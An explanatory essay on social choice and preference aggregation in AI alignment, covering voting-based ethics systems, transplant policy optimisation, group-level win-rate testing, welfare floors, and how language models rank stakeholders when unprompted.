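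In tests on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers without losing efficiency. Participants considered it fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. These results don't show that the algorithm is a Pareto improvement on the dispatchers, because an organisation that used to receive many donations may receive fewer under the algorithm.

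Someone also has to decide how many votes each group gets. If each participant has one vote, eight recipient organisations have more influence than three employees. Bachmann and colleagues argue that stakeholders should set these weights democratically, for instance through a council that takes expert advice.

### The Moral Machine's average voter

The Moral Machine website asked visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die whatever it does. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of these comparisons, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that would make the choice by vote. It has four steps:

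1. Collect comparisons from each voter.
2. Fit a model of each voter's preferences.
3. Combine the individual models into one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary to predict how voters would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule.

The summary gives each option an average utility plus random noise, with the same spread for every option. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest average wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Borda count, Copeland's rule and plurality voting all meet these conditions. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on the same proof, using weaker notions of when one option dominates another.

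The choice of voting rule stops mattering only because the summary has already removed the disagreements that would make the rules choose different winners. In the earlier case of five annotators, a majority prefers A to each alternative, but B has the highest Borda count. No summary of this kind can reproduce that pattern, because its highest-scoring option always wins both the majority comparisons and the Borda count. The third step has therefore already done most of the aggregation that would otherwise be left to the voting rule.

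In the working system, that step averages the voters' weights on features such as the number and age of the victims. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how such averaging affects minorities. Suppose 70% of voters care only about one feature and 30% care only about another, equally strongly. The average weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so when the groups disagree, the minority's option wins only if its lead on the minority's feature is more than 7/3 times the other option's lead on the majority's feature. This happens in about 26% of disputes if differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. If the groups' weight vectors are 150° apart instead of 90°, the figure falls to about 13%.

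Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning and summarising steps in simulations and then on the Moral Machine data. These tests measure how well the system reproduces people's judgements about strangers, so they can't show whether anyone would be better off in a car that followed those judgements.

### Predicted rankings in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, is meant to produce statements that a divided group can endorse. Members write their opinions on a question. A language model drafts several candidate statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

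The Schulze method handles majority cycles by favouring the larger majorities. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 7–2, B to C by 6–3 and C to A by 5–4. The method in effect discards the narrowest result and ranks the options A, B, C. It also never ranks one option above another that every member prefers, but here this applies to the members' predicted preferences.

Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and group members' views often moved closer together. Researchers have since reused data from such projects to test other methods, as Nasipuri and colleagues did with the machine's rankings.

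A vote can only choose among the options on the list. The Pareto test has the same limitation, because a change can be an improvement for everyone while a much better option is missing. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses a case study of algorithmic student assignment to argue that participation based on individual preferences may hold back progress towards social justice. Bachmann and colleagues would consult stakeholders earlier, starting with the decision whether to build an AI system at all.

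### Averaging people's priorities for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) average utilities instead of counting votes. They asked people which of two sets of results for the whole system was better, rather than which of two patients should get an organ, as in earlier studies. They then used an optimisation program to find a policy that achieves good results.

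The 26 participants came from academic communities and each answered about 40 comparisons on average. The program used the answers to fit each person's weights on six objectives. On ten further questions, each person's fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding questions that people called too close to decide. The average weights were 0.37 for life years gained per donor heart, 0.28 for survival while waiting, 0.04 for the distance a heart travels, and about 0.1 for each of the other three objectives, which were all transplant rates.

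Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a policy to maximise the average utility and simulated it on the US waiting list from April to December 2019.

| Objective | Present US policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within one year | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged areas | 58.8% | 66.2% |
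| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Average miles per donor heart | 610 | 731 |
| Average utility of participants | 0.308 | 0.441 |

The new policy does better on five objectives and worse on distance, so a participant who put nearly all their weight on distance would not prefer it. The average utility doesn't show whether all 26 participants would prefer the new policy, but the researchers could check this using each participant's weights.

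Even unanimous support from the participants would not make the policy a Pareto improvement for patients. A patient who would get a heart under the present rules may not get one under the new policy, and could die as a result. The participants compared totals for the whole system, which don't identify these patients.

### Where the interpersonal comparison enters

Scaling up one person's weights gives that person more influence on the average without changing their ranking, so Zilberstein and colleagues have to put everyone's weights on a common scale. Their aggregation method treats each person's weights as a vector and scales it to length 1. They note that one could instead scale each person's weights to add up to 1.

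These conventions can lead to different decisions. Suppose Ana cares only about life years and Ben cares equally about life years and the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. A proposed policy lowers life years by 0.15 and raises the transplant rate by 0.40, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Ana's weights | Ben's weights | Ana's change | Ben's change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.150 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
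| Arrows of length 1 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.150 | +0.177 | +0.027 |

The policy fails under the first convention and passes under the second, although Ana's and Ben's rankings of the outcomes are the same in both rows. Changing the convention makes Ben's gain count for 41% more against Ana's loss. Asking either of them more questions would not show which convention is right, because their answers reveal only which of two outcomes each prefers.

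A ranking rule needs no such convention. Ana ranks the present policy first and Ben ranks the proposed one first, so a majority vote and a Borda count both give a tie, however long the arrows are. The rule still gives the two people equal influence, which, as Baccelli argued, is another kind of comparison between them, though one that doesn't depend on units of utility.

Noothigattu and colleagues criticise a related shortcut in a study of kidney exchange. In that study, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare eight types of patient, and used the fitted weights to measure the social value of a transplant. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's fitted weight is nine times as large, but saving the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much.

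### What a 55% win rate can hide

Developers often compare a new model with an old one by asking people which response they prefer and reporting how often the new model wins. Even if the new model wins 55% of the time overall, 45% of people could be worse off, because 55% might always prefer its responses while the other 45% never do.

The same 55% would result if each of the 100 people preferred the new model in 55% of their own comparisons. But they could all still lose overall. If a person gains 1 unit from each better response and loses 2 from each worse one, they have a net loss of 35 units over 100 requests.

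A test for a Pareto improvement has to pass for every group, which takes far more data than testing the average. Suppose the true win rate is 55% in each of ten groups of equal size, and each comparison comes from a different person. The table shows how many comparisons a developer needs for an 80% chance of passing, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Claim to establish | Comparisons per group | Total |
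|---|---|---|
| The overall win rate is above 50% | 62 | 620 |
| The win rate is above 50% in all ten groups | 1,330 | 13,300 |

For an 80% chance that all ten groups pass, each must have about a 98% chance of passing, so each group needs more than twice as many comparisons as the whole population did before. The 5% level needs no further correction because the developer makes the claim only if every group passes.

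An indifferent group, with a true win rate of 50%, will fail this test about 95% of the time, although the new model doesn't harm it. The developer could instead require evidence that the group's win rate is at least 48%. An indifferent group would then need about 3,900 comparisons for an 80% chance of passing, and the test would tolerate small losses.

A developer who approves a model because no group shows a significant loss can easily miss harm to small groups. If a group's true win rate is 40% and the developer has 50 comparisons from it, a significance test will miss the harm about two-thirds of the time.

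Checking for harm to each group can miss losses among its members, just as checking the whole population can. Testing individuals directly would take hundreds of answers from each person, so a practical check has to use a model of the person to predict most of those answers.

### A total for each person

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give a method for this kind of check. They fit each person's weights on the features of the options, and then calculate how well the person does over all the decisions a system makes. The baseline is a system that chooses between the two options at random. A person's welfare is the average, over decisions, of

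(value of the first option − value of the second) × (chance that the system picks the first − ½)

The values are the person's own. The total is positive if the person does better than under random choice and negative if they do worse.

Suppose a food charity faces two equally common decisions, each between a nearer recipient and a needier one. In decision 1, the nearer recipient is 4 units closer and 3 units less needy. In decision 2, it is 1 unit closer and 2 units less needy. Ana values only closeness, Chloe values only need, and Ben values both equally. The table shows what each person gains if the food goes to the nearer recipient instead of the needier one.

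| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Decision 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

A system that maximises the sum picks the nearer recipient in decision 1 and the needier one in decision 2. Chloe's welfare is the average of −3 × ½ and −2 × −½, which is −0.25. She would do better if the charity tossed a coin each time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid repeating the calculation for everyone by summarising the system's behaviour in an impact vector. Each entry is how much more of a feature the system delivers than random choice would, multiplied by the same factor of ½. Here the entries are 0.75 for closeness and −0.25 for need. A person's welfare is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by that person's weight on the feature. This gives 0.75 for Ana, 0.50 for Ben and −0.25 for Chloe.

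### Setting a limit on harm

A developer can require that nobody's welfare fall below some floor, and then maximise total welfare among the systems that remain. With a floor of zero, at least one system always qualifies, because choosing at random gives everybody exactly zero. In the example, the best of these systems still gives the food to the needier recipient in decision 2, but picks the nearer one in decision 1 only five times out of six.

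| System | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| Follow a randomly chosen person each time | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| Maximise the sum with a floor of zero | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.83 |

The floor has the same effect as raising Chloe's weight from 1 to 1⅔, the point at which her loss in decision 1 balances the others' gains. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove the general result that a floor works like extra weight for only the people it protects.

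The middle row matters because developers usually train models on pooled comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if people's utilities are linear in the features and the training questions match those the system will face, this training gives each person the same welfare as they would get if the system picked an annotator at random for each question and followed that annotator's choice. In the example, pooled training harms Chloe and leaves all three people worse off than the system with the floor does, so switching to the floor would be a strict Pareto improvement.

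The random rule does satisfy the paper's "unanimity" condition, but that condition applies only when everyone has identical preferences, so it is much less demanding than the weak Pareto principle.

Checking Chloe's total requires knowing how strongly she feels about each decision. If decision 1 mattered 2 units to her and decision 2 mattered 3, she would still prefer the needier recipient in both, but her welfare under the system that maximises the sum would be +0.25 instead of −0.25.

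Checking the floor doesn't require comparing Chloe with anyone else. Multiplying all her values by ten changes her total from −0.25 to −2.5, which is still a loss. Maximising the sum requires both kinds of information. If we multiply Ana's values by ten, the system with the highest sum becomes one that also chooses the nearer recipient in decision 2, and Chloe's welfare falls to −1.25. Choosing the best system above the floor therefore still requires comparing values between people.

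Other floors can also require comparisons between people. A floor that lets everyone lose up to 0.1 units assumes that a unit means the same for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider letting each person lose at most a fixed share, such as 5%, of the most they could gain. This needs no common unit, but it treats equal shares as equally acceptable losses.

A person can do better than under random choice and still lose from a change. Suppose the charity currently always picks the nearer recipient, which gives Ana 1.25, the highest total she can get. Every system in the table would then make her worse off, including the one with the floor. To test for a Pareto improvement on the current system, the developer must set each person's floor at their current welfare. The framework allows this, and also a looser version in which people accept a personal loss if the average gain is large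 enough in proportion.

### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolley problems

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four sets of real choices: decisions between kidney patients, the WeBuildAI food comparisons, Moral Machine dilemmas, and preferences between chatbot responses in a dataset called Community Alignment. In the chatbot data, which covers 2,387 annotators, maximising the sum, training on pooled comparisons and following a randomly chosen person's preferences each left some annotators worse off than random choice would. Setting a floor prevented losses larger than the floor allowed, but it lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more.

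Most of that loss came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's. Protecting them makes the outcome worse for the others, much as one person's veto does under the Pareto test. The developer can see the loss and decide whether to accept it, but the calculation doesn't show whether those few people deserve the protection.

The next table shows how well the fitted weights predicted answers left out of the fitting, and how consistent the estimates of people's effects on one another were. To measure consistency, the researchers split the answers randomly into two halves, calculated from each half how much including each person's data changes everyone else's welfare, and correlated the two sets of results. The last column gives the share of the highest possible total welfare that is lost by following a random person each time.

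| Data | Answers predicted correctly | Correlation between halves | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 87.8% | 0.90 | 15.7% |
| Food donations | 79.5% | 0.46 | 31.0% |
| Chatbot responses | 74.5% | 0.39 | 26.0% |
| Moral Machine | 60.1% | 0.08 | 41.8% |

The loss from following a random person is smallest where people agree most. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on whether a feature counts for or against an option but differ over how much. In the other two datasets, many also disagree on whether a feature counts for or against an option.

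The kidney data is the best suited to checking whether a system harms individual people. Each person answered several hundred questions, and when a question was repeated, people changed their answers only 6.9% of the time. The Moral Machine weights predict a person's choices only slightly better than chance, so using them to calculate whether a system harms a particular voter is unreliable. The food data falls in between, with 45 answers from each of 19 people.

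The strengths of preference are also estimates. Wojtowicz and colleagues infer them from people's choices using a Bradley-Terry model, so a small but obvious difference between options can look like an important one. A floor protects only the people whose weights the developer has. They prove that if the sample is representative, average welfare in the wider population comes close to its maximum as the sample grows, but this doesn't guarantee anything for an individual outside the sample.

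### When the AI decides whose interests come first

Because collecting each stakeholder's preferences is expensive, a developer might instead tell a model to balance everyone's interests. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tested which priorities a model applies when nobody specifies any. In each of eight business scenarios, the model received requests from shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability advocates, and had to rank the five stakeholders by priority. In one scenario, a firm had to cut costs, and shareholders wanted deep cuts while employees wanted no layoffs.

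Park compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions and behave in line with its aims. Each version ranked the stakeholders 50 times per scenario.

| | Base version | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Distance from equal weights | 0.316 | 0.300 |

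The last row shows how far the stakeholders' Borda scores, scaled to add up to 1, are from a fifth each. Training changed which stakeholder came first but left the weights almost as unequal as before. Equal weights aren't necessarily right, since a decision about dividends may properly concern shareholders more than communities. But the same firm would get different priorities from the two versions, and neither set came from its stakeholders.

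This evidence comes from one small model, and Park did not give GPT or Claude the ranking task. In a separate test, Park gave those models 20 choices between a business objective and a value such as safety or honesty, then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. The GPT model changed its recommendation in 15 of 60 cases and the Claude model in one. Such resistance to pressure may be welcome when the alternative is selling contaminated food, but it also means that a group can't count on a prompt to replace a model's priorities with the group's own.
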